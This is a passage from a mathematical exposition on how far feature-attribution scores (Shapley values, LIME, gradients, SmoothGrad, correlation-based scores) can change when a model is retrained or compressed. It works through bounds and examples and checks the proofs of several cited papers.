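because the absolute weights in each row sum to 2. The score change $\Delta$ is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. If all $d$ scores moved that far, the Euclidean length of the change would be $\sqrt{d(2\varepsilon)^2} = 2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, which is the bound in Lin and colleagues' theorem on changed models. In the running example the bounds are 0.03 for each score and 0.067 for all five together. The actual changes were 0.012 and 0.017.

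The bound of $2\varepsilon$ also holds for global scores, provided $\varepsilon$ bounds the output change on the queries for every row of the explanation sample. Taking absolute values never increases the difference between two scores, and an average of changes can't exceed the largest one.

A single Shapley value can move by the full $2\varepsilon$. Suppose the changed model adds 0.015 to the output whenever C is present and subtracts 0.015 whenever C is absent. Each of C's contributions then grows by 0.03, so C's score rises from 0.16 to 0.19 and C overtakes B. The other four scores stay the same, because each of their contributions is the difference between two outputs that both include C or both exclude it. Apart from the same pattern with the signs reversed, no other pattern of changes moves C by $2\varepsilon$, so two Shapley values cannot both move that far. Leave-one-out scores can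 all rise by $2\varepsilon$ at once, if the full prediction rises by $\varepsilon$ and every output with one feature missing falls by $\varepsilon$.

The analyst can easily check whether the prediction and the base value moved, and can tighten the bound if neither did. The pattern that moves C by 0.03 also raises the prediction to 0.905 and lowers the base value to 0.085, but in the running example neither moved. Each has a weight of size $1/d$ in every Shapley value, so the sizes of the remaining weights sum to $2 - 2/d$. With five features, the bound falls from $2\varepsilon$ to $1.6\varepsilon$, or 0.024.

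There is also a lower limit on how far the scores move. Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the base value, so if the prediction rises by 0.01 and the base value stays the same, the five scores must rise by 0.01 in total, and at least one must rise by at least 0.002.

### A second bound on the whole list of scores

Lin and colleagues give another bound, which uses the spectral norm of $A$, the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch the Euclidean length of a list. If each of the $2^d$ outputs moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the list of outputs moves by at most $\sqrt{2^d}\,\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length. For Banzhaf values the spectral norm is $2/\sqrt{2^d}$, so the list of scores moves by at most the product, $2\varepsilon$, however many features there are.

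Their theorem gives the same bound for Banzhaf values as for the other two methods, $2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, which is looser than necessary. With 100 features, it allows a change of $20\varepsilon$, while their own spectral norm gives a bound of $2\varepsilon$. For Shapley values, the spectral norm is $\sqrt{2/d}$, which gives the better bound only for six or fewer features. The table compares the two bounds for five features, in multiples of $\varepsilon$.

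| Method | One score | All five scores, from row sums | All five scores, from spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 4.5 | 13.9 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Banzhaf value | 2 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| RISE | 1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

RISE, a method designed for images, scores a feature by the average output over the sets that contain it. It doesn't subtract the outputs for sets without the feature, so its weights sum to 1 and its scores can move only half as far as those of methods that do.

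A method that gave every feature a score of 0 would be perfectly stable, so a small constant doesn't by itself make a method good. Lin and colleagues therefore look at methods whose score for a feature always lies between the smallest and largest amounts that the feature adds to any set. Every linear method with this property has absolute weights that sum to 2 in each row, so choosing different weights within this class can't lower the $2\varepsilon$ bound.

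LIME's scores also have the form $Av$ when it fits its simple model by weighted least squares, with or without a ridge penalty. The weights depend on settings such as how much more weight goes to rows close to the original, so the constant in the bound varies with those settings.

### Where the two models have to agree

When a removal method averages over replacement values, $g(x_S) - f(x_S)$ is the average difference between the two models over the rows the method fills in. These rows depend on the method. If the models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every one of them, the average difference is also at most $\varepsilon$.

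Baseline and marginal removal keep some of an applicant's values and replace the rest without regard to those kept, so the resulting row may describe a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. A guarantee for any applicant and any baseline therefore requires the models' outputs to be close on all inputs, including impossible ones. For conditional removal, it is enough for the outputs to be close on realistic data.

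Lin and colleagues also cover the cases in between. Let $Q$ be the probability that a filled-in row falls in a region where the models differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and let $B$ be a limit on the size of any output. The outputs for a feature set then differ by at most

$$\varepsilon Q + 2B(1-Q).$$

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so 1 can replace $2B$ when the outputs are a classifier's probabilities. With $\varepsilon = 0.015$ and one row in ten outside the region, the bound on the outputs is 0.114 and the bound on each score is 0.227. Even this small share of unrealistic rows makes the guarantee useless for the running example, where most of the gaps are smaller than 0.227.

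In one experiment, Lin and colleagues built two four-feature logistic classifiers that give the same predictions on all realistic data. The first has coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the second has 0, 5, 3 and 1. Their predictions match because the first two features are always equal in the data. The two models' Shapley values were almost the same with conditional removal, but could differ greatly with baseline or marginal removal.

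A version with only the first two features shows why. At an input where both equal 1, each model predicts 0.993. Under baseline removal with zeros, the base value is 0.5, and the first model gives feature 1 a score of 0.493 and feature 2 a score of 0. The second model reverses these scores. To compute them, baseline removal evaluates each model where feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0. This combination never occurs in the data, and the models' outputs there differ by 0.493. Conditional removal never evaluates the models there because each feature's value determines the other's, so both models give each feature a score of 0.247.

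When Lin and colleagues weakened the correlation between the two features, the advantage of conditional removal shrank. The models then disagreed on realistic rows as well.

The same weakness makes deliberate deception possible. Lin and colleagues connect their result to an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who modified models so that LIME and SHAP no longer revealed their reliance on sensitive features. Christopher Frye and colleagues showed that conditional removal can expose such features. But conditional removal can also mislead an analyst who wants to know which columns the model uses. In the two-feature example, it gives feature 2 half the credit even though the first model ignores that feature.

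Conditional removal is also hard to carry out. The theorem assumes exact averages over the conditional distribution, but in practice the analyst has to estimate that distribution. For a wine-quality dataset, Lin and colleagues trained a neural network to generate the replacements. If such a generator produces unrealistic rows, the formula with $Q$ applies again.

An analyst who can query both models on every row the method uses can compute both sets of scores directly and does not need the bound. The bound is useful when $\varepsilon$ comes from another source, such as a numerical guarantee for a compressed model or a rule that an updated model's outputs may not differ from the old model's by more than 0.015. Comparing the models' predictions on ordinary test data does not give the $\varepsilon$ needed for baseline and marginal removal.

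### How conservative the removal bounds are

Lin and colleagues say their worst-case bounds are often overly conservative. They tested a companion theorem about input changes on logistic classifiers whose Lipschitz constants they could calculate. For each of 50 sizes of input change, they tried 2,500 combinations of test row and random change, and the largest observed change in the Shapley values stayed below the bound. For conditional removal with two identical features, the bound was infinite, although the observed changes were modest.

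The paper attributes the slack in its bounds to global Lipschitz constants and global limits on the predictions. That explanation fits the theorem about changed inputs, but the $2\varepsilon$ bound for a changed model uses neither. That bound is loose because it allows every output to move by the full $\varepsilon$, in the worst possible combination of directions.

Suppose instead that the 32 output changes were independent and spread evenly between −0.015 and 0.015. The standard deviation of the change in a Shapley value would then be about 0.004, compared with a worst-case change of 0.03. Real changes are rarely independent, since the outputs for all sets that contain C tend to shift in the same direction when a retrained model relies more on C. For most retrained models, the typical change is probably between these two figures.

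Lin and colleagues also replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. On the wine data, the correlation between the original and new removal-based scores fell to nearly zero once the whole network was random. For two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, it stayed around 0.5. An upper bound can't imply that a large change in a model will produce a large change in its scores, although Lin and colleagues present this result as what their bound suggests. The experiment does show that removal-based scores depend on what the model has learned, which is a good reason to want them to be stable.

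In their remaining experiment, networks trained with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had Shapley values that changed less when the inputs changed. None of the four experiments measured $\varepsilon$ for a retrained or compressed network and compared $2\varepsilon$ with the observed score changes, so it is still unknown how loose the bound is for such networks.

### Gradient scores can move without limit

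Gradient-based methods start from the slope of the output in the direction of each feature, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. To see that close outputs don't guarantee close slopes, take any smooth model of one feature and add a small, fast ripple:

$$g(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon \sin(x/\varepsilon^2).$$

The ripple $\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$ changes the outputs by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, because a sine lies between −1 and 1. Its slope is $\cos(x/\varepsilon^2)/\varepsilon$, which equals $1/\varepsilon$ at $x = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the outputs differ by at most 0.01, but the slope at 0 changes by 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the outputs differ by at most 0.001, and the slope changes by 1,000. No bound on the change in slope can therefore depend on $\varepsilon$ alone.

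A small change in outputs can just as easily change the ranking. The model $0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2$ has slopes of 0.5 and 0.4, so feature 1 ranks first. Adding a ripple of size 0.01 in $x_2$ can raise the second slope at 0 to 100.4, which puts feature 2 first.

Integrated Gradients averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. Small output changes can still move these scores a lot. For example, adding $\varepsilon\sin((x_1-x_2)/\varepsilon^2)$ to a model changes no output by more than $\varepsilon$. But for the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), it raises feature 1's score by $1/\varepsilon$ and lowers feature 2's by the same amount. This happens because the two features are equal all along the line, where the added term is steepest. The term is also zero there, so the outputs on the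 line don't change at all.

Trained networks don't usually contain ripples this extreme, but Lin and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers manipulated neural networks to produce gradient explanations of their choosing. In one of them, Christopher Anders and colleagues attributed this to the many degrees of freedom in a network's gradients.

### A bound for smooth models

The ripple prevents a bound because its slope changes extremely fast, so limiting how fast the slope can change restores one. Suppose the gradients of both models are $\beta$-Lipschitz near the input, meaning a move of length $s$ changes either gradient by at most $\beta s$. Let $h(s)$ be the difference $g - f$ after feature $i$ moves by $s$ from its current value, and let $D$ be the slope of $h$ at $s=0$, which is the change in the score. If $D$ is negative, we can swap the two models to make it positive.

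The slope of $h$ can change by at most $2\beta$ per unit, because each model contributes at most $\beta$. At a distance $s$ it is therefore at least $D - 2\beta|s|$. Adding up the slope from $-t$ to $t$ gives

$$h(t) - h(-t) \ge 2Dt - 2\beta t^2.$$

The outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at both ends, so the left side is at most $2\varepsilon$. Rearranging gives

$$D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{t} + \beta t.$$

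The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{\varepsilon/\beta}$, where it equals

$$D \le 2\sqrt{\beta\varepsilon}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the slope moves by at most 0.2. This bound requires the outputs to be close and the gradients to be Lipschitz within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\beta} = 0.1$ on each side of the feature's value. If these assumptions hold only within 0.05 on each side, setting $t = 0.05$ in the earlier inequality gives a bound of 0.25. If the feature is at the edge of its range and can move in only one direction, a similar argument gives a bound of $2\sqrt{2\beta\varepsilon}$, or 0.28, and requires the assumptions to hold for 0.14 in that direction.

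The constant can't be improved. If the two models differ by $0.2s - s|s|$ for $s$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and each accounts for half of the difference, both meet the conditions with $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the slope of the difference at 0 is exactly 0.2.

The square root makes this guarantee much weaker than the one for removal-based scores. Making the outputs 100 times closer reduces the bound on a removal-based score by a factor of 100, but reduces the bound on a slope by a factor of only 10. The value of $\beta$ also depends on the units of the features, so the analyst should choose the scaling before computing the bound.

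$\beta$ is hard to find. Lin and colleagues note that Lipschitz constants, whether for a model or its gradient, take a lot of computation for realistic networks. Many common networks are made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, where the slope jumps, so $\beta$ may not exist. If neither model has a kink within a distance $r$ of the feature's value, $\beta$ is 0 there and the bound is $\varepsilon/r$.

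The analyst can also change the explanation method. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, a standard identity turns the average slope of $h$ into an average of $h$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}(x+\sigma z)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(x+\sigma z)\,z_i\right],$$

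where $h$ is now the difference $g - f$ as a function of all the features and $z$ holds independent standard normal draws. Since $h$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in size and the average of $|z_i|$ is about 0.8, a SmoothGrad score moves by at most $0.8\,\varepsilon/\sigma$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 0.08, and it needs no $\beta$. It does need the models to be close on the noisy copies, which may be unrealistic. It also holds only for the full average. With 50 noisy copies, the ripple of size 0.01 would still leave a typical error of about 10 in the slope.

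### Bounding gradients through the model's parameters

A retrained model often has the same architecture as the original, so the analyst can compare the two models' parameters as well as their outputs. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) bound how much a shift in the training data changes the parameters, and then how much that change in the parameters changes the gradients.

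For parameters $\theta_1$ before retraining and $\theta_2$ after, their first bound is

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C.$$

Here $d(D_1,D_2)$ is the average distance between matching rows of the old and new training data, $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for how much the loss changes when a row changes, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay. The constant $C$ is small if the two models fit their data about equally well. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term if $L$ stays the same.

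The second step multiplies this distance by the average sensitivity of the input gradient to the parameters, measured along the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. The product is an upper bound on the change in the gradient averaged over inputs, so the explanation for one applicant may change by more than this bound.

The first step assumes that training finds a unique minimum, which is a strong assumption for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes no output or gradient but can move the parameters a long way. Two networks trained from different random starts can differ this way, and the bound is then far too large. The bound is better suited to fine-tuning, where the new model starts from the old one's parameters.

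For a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues limit the sensitivity to $\|\theta\| + \beta\varphi(\theta)$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the activation function and $\varphi$ combines the products of the weights along each path from an input to the output. The printed proof omits a factor that grows with the number of features, $d$. Take five features and one hidden unit with the softplus activation (a smooth version of ReLU), incoming weights of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1. The proof gives an upper limit of 1 for the square root of the sum of squared sensitivities, but the actual value is $\sqrt{5}/2$, or about 1.12. Multiplying the limit by $\sqrt{2d}$ repairs this step. The practical advice to use more weight decay and less curvature doesn't depend on the missing factor.

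Their experiments support that advice. They retrained networks after a real shift in a dataset labelled WHO and measured how well the old and new explanations agreed on the five most important features, on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

| Explanation method | ReLU, no weight decay | ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | Softplus, low curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
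| LIME | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The retrained networks' test accuracy was between 92.5 and 93.7 percent in all three columns, so stability improved with little loss of accuracy. For decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, which the theory doesn't cover, simpler models gave more stable explanations only in some cases.

SHAP and LIME did worse here than the plain gradient, although removal-based scores have the better guarantee. That guarantee only helps when $\varepsilon$ is small, and retraining on shifted data may change the outputs a lot. LIME and this version of SHAP also add sampling noise, and Meyer and colleagues attribute LIME's instability mostly to the number of samples. SmoothGrad's high agreement is consistent with the bound of $0.8\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, but $\varepsilon$ wasn't measured, so we can't confirm from the table that the bound explains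 it.

### Multiplying two Lipschitz constants

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, a separate paper from the one on correlation ratios, propose a reliability score equal to 1 divided by 1 plus the average change in the explanation. Their stability theorem multiplies two constants. If an input moves by at most $r$, a model with Lipschitz constant $L_f$ changes its output by at most $L_f r$. If the explanation changes by at most $L_E$ times the change in the output, it changes by at most

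$$L_E L_f r.$$

With $L_f = 2$, $L_E = 3$ and $r = 0.01$, the limit is 0.06. This limit applies to one model when its input changes, so it doesn't directly answer the analyst's question about retraining.

The more serious difficulty is that $L_E$ may not exist. It can exist only if inputs with equal outputs always have equal explanations, and common methods don't meet this condition. For the model $x_1 + x_2$ with a baseline of zeros, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an output of 1, but their Shapley values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output changes by 0 and the explanation by 1.41, so no finite $L_E$ exists. A finite $L_E$ does exist in special cases, for instance when the explanation is the same for every input, or when a single feature's score is a fixed multiple of the output.

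A footnote in the same paper defines the explanation as a function of the input. Under that definition, the explanation may well have a Lipschitz constant, but that constant alone bounds the change in the explanation, so $L_f$ is not needed.

Lin and colleagues' approach fixes the argument for removal-based methods. These methods' explanations depend on the outputs for all $2^d$ feature sets, and Shapley values change by at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times the largest change in any of those outputs. Under baseline or marginal removal, moving the input by $r$ changes each output by at most $L_f r$, so the explanation changes by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L_f r$, which is their theorem for changed inputs. This fix doesn't work for plain gradients, because the ripple can change the slope by any amount while the outputs hardly change.

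Sengupta and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight by constructing a one-dimensional model and explanation for which the change equals the bound. For example, if $f(x) = L_f x$ and $E(y) = L_E y$, moving $x$ by $r$ changes the explanation by exactly $L_E L_f r$. So no smaller multiple of $L_E L_f r$ would bound the change for every model and explanation with these constants. The example has only one feature, so it has no ranking that could change. The theorem also doesn't show that $L_E$ exists for SHAP or any other method in use, or that the bound is close to the changes seen in practice.

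For a changed model, they give a different result: the explanation changes by at most a constant times the change in the parameters. They assume this constant, whereas Meyer and colleagues try to derive theirs from the network.

The paper's experiments compare explanations between training checkpoints, but the results table doesn't show how much the outputs changed, so it can't be used to test a bound in terms of $\varepsilon$. The table also lists the change for SHAP on a human-activity dataset as −0.2885, which can't be right as labelled because the paper defines the change as an average of distances, and distances can't be negative.

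### Relative output stability

Even when $L_E$ may not exist, an analyst can measure how much an explanation changes relative to the output near one input. In 2022, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues proposed such a measure, called relative output stability. It divides the change in each importance score by the original score, takes the norm of the resulting vector, and divides that by the change in the model's outputs before they are converted to probabilities. A small floor on the denominator prevents division by zero. The measure is the largest value of this ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, so despite its name, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

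An analyst could adapt the measure to retraining by keeping the input fixed and comparing the two models, but when the prediction doesn't change, the ratio depends on the arbitrary floor in its denominator. In the running example, the scores of B and C changed by 6.7 and 7.5 percent, so the vector of relative changes has Euclidean length 0.10. The prediction stayed the same, so the ratio is 0.10 divided by the floor.

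Dividing by the largest output change over all 32 feature sets, 0.012, gives a ratio of 8.4. This ratio does reflect how the models differ, but it is very sensitive to unimportant features because the change in scores is divided by the original scores. If a sixth feature's score had gone from 0.001 to 0.002, that 100 percent change would have outweighed the swap of B and C. For removal-based scores, $\Delta/\varepsilon$ is a better measure to report. It is at most 2 for Shapley, Banzhaf or leave-one-out scores, and it is 1 in the running example.

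## Scores built from means and variances: what the moment assumptions must say

Some global scores use only the rows of the explanation sample and the model's outputs on those rows. The simplest is the correlation between a feature and the output. In the running example, the analyst could run the model on 10,000 past applicants and rank features A to E by how strongly each correlates with the predicted risk of default.

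These scores need no artificial rows, so the analyst can measure the relevant output change by running both models on the sample. But a feature the model ignores can still score highly if it is correlated with one the model uses.

Correlations are computed from means, variances and covariances. A guarantee that they are stable needs more than an upper limit on the variances, because a correlation has standard deviations in its denominator and becomes unstable when they are small.

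### How far a correlation can move

Let $x_j$ be the feature's value in row $j$, $y_j$ the original output and $e_j$ the error, meaning the new output minus the original one. Subtract the mean from each list and call the results $\tilde x$, $\tilde y$ and $\tilde e$. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\tilde x\cdot\tilde y}{\|\tilde x\|\,\|\tilde y\|} = u\cdot v,$$

where $u = \tilde x/\|\tilde x\|$ and $v = \tilde y/\|\tilde y\|$ both have length 1. Retraining leaves $u$ alone and replaces $v$ with $v' = (\tilde y+\tilde e)/\|\tilde y+\tilde e\|$. Since $u$ has length 1, the correlation moves by at most $\|v'-v\|$.

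We can get from $v$ to $v'$ in two steps. First add $\tilde e$ to $\tilde y$ but keep dividing by the old length, which moves the vector by $\|\tilde e\|/\|\tilde y\|$. Then rescale the result to length 1. The lengths of $\tilde y+\tilde e$ and $\tilde y$ differ by at most $\|\tilde e\|$, so this step also moves the vector by at most $\|\tilde e\|/\|\tilde y\|$. Adding the two steps gives

$$|r'-r| \le \frac{2\|\tilde e\|}{\|\tilde y\|} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{RMS}(e)}{\mathrm{SD}(y)},$$

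where RMS(e) is the root mean square of the centred errors and SD(y) is the standard deviation of the original outputs. If the RMS is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.2, no feature's correlation can move by more than 0.1.

Centring the errors removes any constant shift, which doesn't affect correlations. If the new model's outputs are all 0.05 higher, for example, every centred error is 0. The centred RMS error is never larger than the largest absolute error, so $2\varepsilon/\mathrm{SD}(y)$ is also a valid bound. For the analyst's limit of 0.015, it is 0.15.

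The factor of 2 is larger than necessary when the errors are small. If $\tilde e$ is 5 percent as long as $\tilde y$, it can turn $\tilde y$ by at most arcsin 0.05, or about 2.9 degrees. This can change a correlation of 0 by at most 0.05 and a correlation of 0.9 by at most 0.023. The full factor is necessary only when the errors are about as large as the spread of the outputs, since slightly larger errors can reverse the outputs and change a correlation from 1 to −1.

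### Why the output variance needs a lower limit

Suppose four applicants have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a feature, and the model predicts 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 for them. The correlation between the feature and the predictions is 1. A retrained model predicts 0.504, 0.503, 0.502 and 0.501. No output has changed by more than 0.003, but the correlation is now −1.

A lower limit on the variance excludes this case, but an upper limit doesn't, since both sets of outputs have a variance of about 0.000001. The same problem can arise when a model predicts a rare event and its predictions are close to 0.02 for almost everyone. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the errors have an RMS of 0.01, the bound is 2, the whole range of a correlation.

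Scaling each feature to have variance 1 and ranking by covariance with the output avoids the division by SD(y), but the analyst still has to compare the error with the spread of the outputs. The order is the same as for correlation, because a correlation is this covariance divided by SD(y), which all the features share. The covariances move by at most RMS(e), and this bound needs no lower limit on the output variance. However, none of the covariances can be larger in size than SD(y), so when the outputs barely vary, the gaps between features are tiny too.

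The same ratio appears in research on engineering simulations, which uses the Sobol' index, the share of the output's variance that a feature or group of features accounts for. Simulations can be slow, so researchers often compute the index from a faster approximation. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) shows that the resulting error is at most proportional to the fraction of the output's standard deviation that the approximation leaves unexplained. The converse is false, since two functions can have nearly equal indices and still be far apart.

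*Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011) starts instead from a separate error limit for each row. It evaluates the approximation on pairs of rows that share only one feature's value and treats the index as the slope of a line that predicts one output of each pair from the other. The error limits then give lower and upper limits on this slope. The slope has a measure of spread in its denominator, and the method works only if a lower limit on one of its coefficients is positive. According to the paper, this is realistic when the approximation is fairly accurate. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) adds the error from a finite random sample and computes confidence intervals that allow for both errors.

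### Changing the output of one row

Sometimes two models agree on almost every row and differ on a few. The smallest such change affects one row. The covariance between a feature and the output is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(x_j-\bar x)\,y_j,$$

so adding $\delta$ to the output of row $j$ moves it by exactly $(x_j-\bar x)\,\delta/n$.

Suppose $n$ is 10,000 and the feature has variance 1. If one row's feature value is 3 above the mean and its output rises by 0.1, the covariance rises by 0.00003. If no value in any sample can be more than 3 from the mean, this is the most that changing one output by 0.1 can move the covariance. Doubling the number of rows halves this maximum, so it is of order $1/n$.

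A limit on the variance alone gives a weaker bound. Even if the variance is at most 1, a single row can contribute the whole sum of squared deviations, so its value can be as far as $\sqrt{n} = 100$ from the mean. Changing that row's output by 0.1 moves the covariance by 0.001, about 33 times as much as before. The bound is now of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many rows.

Ordinary data can contain values many standard deviations from the mean. For example, a yes/no feature that marks a past bankruptcy might be "yes" for only one of 10,000 applicants. Its values are only 0 and 1, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so the single "yes" is 100 standard deviations from the mean. If that applicant's output rises by 0.1 and the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the feature's correlation with the output changes by about 0.005. For a feature that is "yes" for half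 the applicants, the same rise changes the correlation by roughly 0.00005. A limit on a feature's values therefore has to be relative to its standard deviation.

If one output changes by $\delta$, the centred errors have an RMS just under $\delta/\sqrt{n}$. By the general bound from the previous derivation, the correlation then moves by at most $2\delta/(\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SD}(y))$, or 0.01 here, for any feature that isn't constant. This bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a bound that shrinks as $1/n$ requires limits on individual values.

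The change $\delta$ needs a bound too. Probabilities can't change by more than 1, but unscaled outputs can. If only the variance of the outputs is bounded, $\delta$ can also grow like $\sqrt{n}$, and a single row can matter as much in a sample of a million as in a sample of a hundred.

### The Correlation Impact Ratio

The Correlation Impact Ratio, or CIR, is a recent score of this kind with published stability theorems. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, describe it as a measure of how a feature and the model's outputs move together after centring. In their 2026 paper on the ratio, Sengupta and colleagues define it as

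$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{n\left[(\bar x-m)^2+(\bar y-m)^2\right]}{\sum_j (x_j-m)^2+\sum_j (y_j-m)^2}, \qquad m = \frac{\bar x+\bar y}{2}.$$

The point $m$ lies halfway between the feature's mean and the output's mean, so each mean is half the difference away from it. Splitting each sum in the denominator into a variance and a squared distance from $m$ gives

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{\tfrac12(\bar x-\bar y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(y)+\tfrac12(\bar x-\bar y)^2},$$

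a form that also appears in the paper's supplement. It contains two means and two variances but no product of $x_j$ and $y_j$, so it cannot register whether high values of the feature go with high outputs. If we shuffle the outputs among the rows, the means and variances stay the same and so does the score.

The supplement has a five-row example for checking this, with feature values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 and outputs 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.5. The means are 2.4 and 1.12, so $m$ is 1.76. The numerator is 4.096 and the denominator is 9.624, so the score is 0.426, as the paper reports. The table gives the same five outputs in other orders.

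| Order of the outputs | Correlation | CIR as defined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 1.5 (original) | 0.965 | 0.426 |
| 1.1, 0.8, 1.3, 1.5, 0.9 | −0.031 | 0.426 |
| 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 | −0.949 | 0.426 |

The score depends on the feature's units and zero point. Subtracting 1.28 from every feature value makes the two means equal, and the score drops to 0 while the correlation remains 0.965. A feature identical to the output also scores 0. If the analyst standardises the features and the output to mean 0 and variance 1, as is common, every feature scores 0 and the score cannot rank them.

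These results contradict the paper's claims that the score is 0 for independent variables and 1 for perfectly aligned ones. The claims make more sense under the paper's other formulas. We can evaluate each formula on the five rows, first with the original outputs and then with the order in the table's second row.

| Place in the paper | Formula | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Difference of means against total scatter | 0.426 | 0.426 |
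| Theorem that unifies the variants | Squared difference of means over summed variances | 1.482 | 1.482 |
| Proof that the score is bounded | Squared cosine, with the feature centred at $m$ | 0.668 | 0.001 |
| Version for a single class | $r^2$ | 0.931 | 0.001 |
| Version for standardised variables | $r^2/(1+r^2)$ | 0.482 | 0.001 |

The second formula can give values above 1, although the paper presents it as the general form of a score between 0 and 1. The last formula cannot follow from the definition, which gives 0 for standardised variables.

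The published rankings may still come from a sensible formula. On a synthetic dataset with linear relationships, Sengupta and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.979 between the CIR ranking and one from canonical correlation, which for one feature and one output is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. A score that ignores which feature value goes with which output value would agree that closely only by coincidence. They also mention covariance-based statistics when describing their experiments, so the software probably computes something close to $r^2$. That makes the rankings more credible, but the proofs still have to apply to the formula that produced those rankings.

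### The one-row theorem

One of the paper's theorems bounds the change in the score by a constant times $1/n$ when the output of a single row changes. The supplement assumes finite second moments, and the proof ends with the remark that the constant depends on the boundedness of the means and variances.

The proof correctly finds that the mean output moves by $\delta/n$. It then takes the variance of the outputs to move by order $1/n$ too, citing a standard result. The exact change in the variance is

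$$\frac{1}{n}\left[2\delta\,(y_j-\bar y)+\delta^2\left(1-\frac1n\right)\right].$$

This is of order $1/n$ if $\delta$ and the row's distance from the mean are both bounded by constants. A bound on the variance doesn't imply these bounds.

For a counterexample, take 10,000 rows and a feature with mean 1 and variance 1. Suppose every output is 0, and then one changes to 100. The output variance rises from 0 to just under 1, so all the means and variances stay at or below 1. The score as defined falls from 0.333 to 0.197. With a million rows and one output changed to 1,000, it still falls by 0.134. The effect of one row does not shrink as the sample grows, so the theorem is false under its stated assumptions.

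When the outputs are a classifier's probabilities, neither $\delta$ nor the distance from the mean can exceed 1, so the variance changes by less than $3/n$. The score then changes by order $1/n$ as long as its denominator stays above a fixed positive number, which the feature's own variance usually ensures.

### The sensitivity theorem

Sengupta and colleagues call their other score-level result the correlation-impact sensitivity theorem. It has three assumptions. The model $g$ has a local Lipschitz constant $L$ for feature $i$, so changing the feature by $t$ changes the output by at most $L|t|$. The feature has some correlation with the outputs, positive or negative. The average squared deviations of the feature and of the outputs are at most $K^2$, measured from their own means in the main text and from $m$ in the supplement.

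For a feature with score $\eta$, the theorem then states that positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ exist such that the output changes by at most

$$c_1\,\eta\,|t| \ \text{ if the correlation is zero or positive,} \qquad \frac{c_2}{2K^2-\eta^2}\,|t| \ \text{ if it is negative.}$$

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that features with higher scores produce larger local changes in the output. But in the supplement's proof, they set $c_1 = L/\eta$ and $c_2 = L(2K^2-\eta^2)$. Substituting these constants gives $L|t|$ in both cases, which only restates the first assumption. With $L = 2$, $c_1$ is 5 for a feature that scores 0.4 and 20 for one that scores 0.1. The bound is $2|t|$ for both features, so it doesn't depend on the score.

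Even a real upper limit would not support their conclusion, because a high limit doesn't force the output to move far.

The constants also have problems. If $\eta$ is 0, $c_1$ requires division by zero. According to a footnote, standardisation excludes this case in practice, but under the paper's definition standardisation makes every score 0. According to the proof for negative correlations, $2K^2-\eta^2$ is always positive, but it is −0.31 when $K$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.9. These values can occur together if the feature's mean is 0.95, the output's mean is 0.05 and both have a standard deviation of 0.15.

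No proof of the theorem can work if the score is the squared correlation and the constant is independent of the score. For the model $g(x) = x^2$ with inputs −1, 0 and 1, the correlation between input and output is 0, so the theorem would require the output to stay constant when the input changes, but the slope at $x = 1$ is 2.

The supplement also contains a second derivation, in which the model is a ratio of two sums and each feature is multiplied by its own score. The slope for each feature in the numerator is then proportional to its score, but only because the derivation assumes the scores are the model's weights, and few real models have this form.

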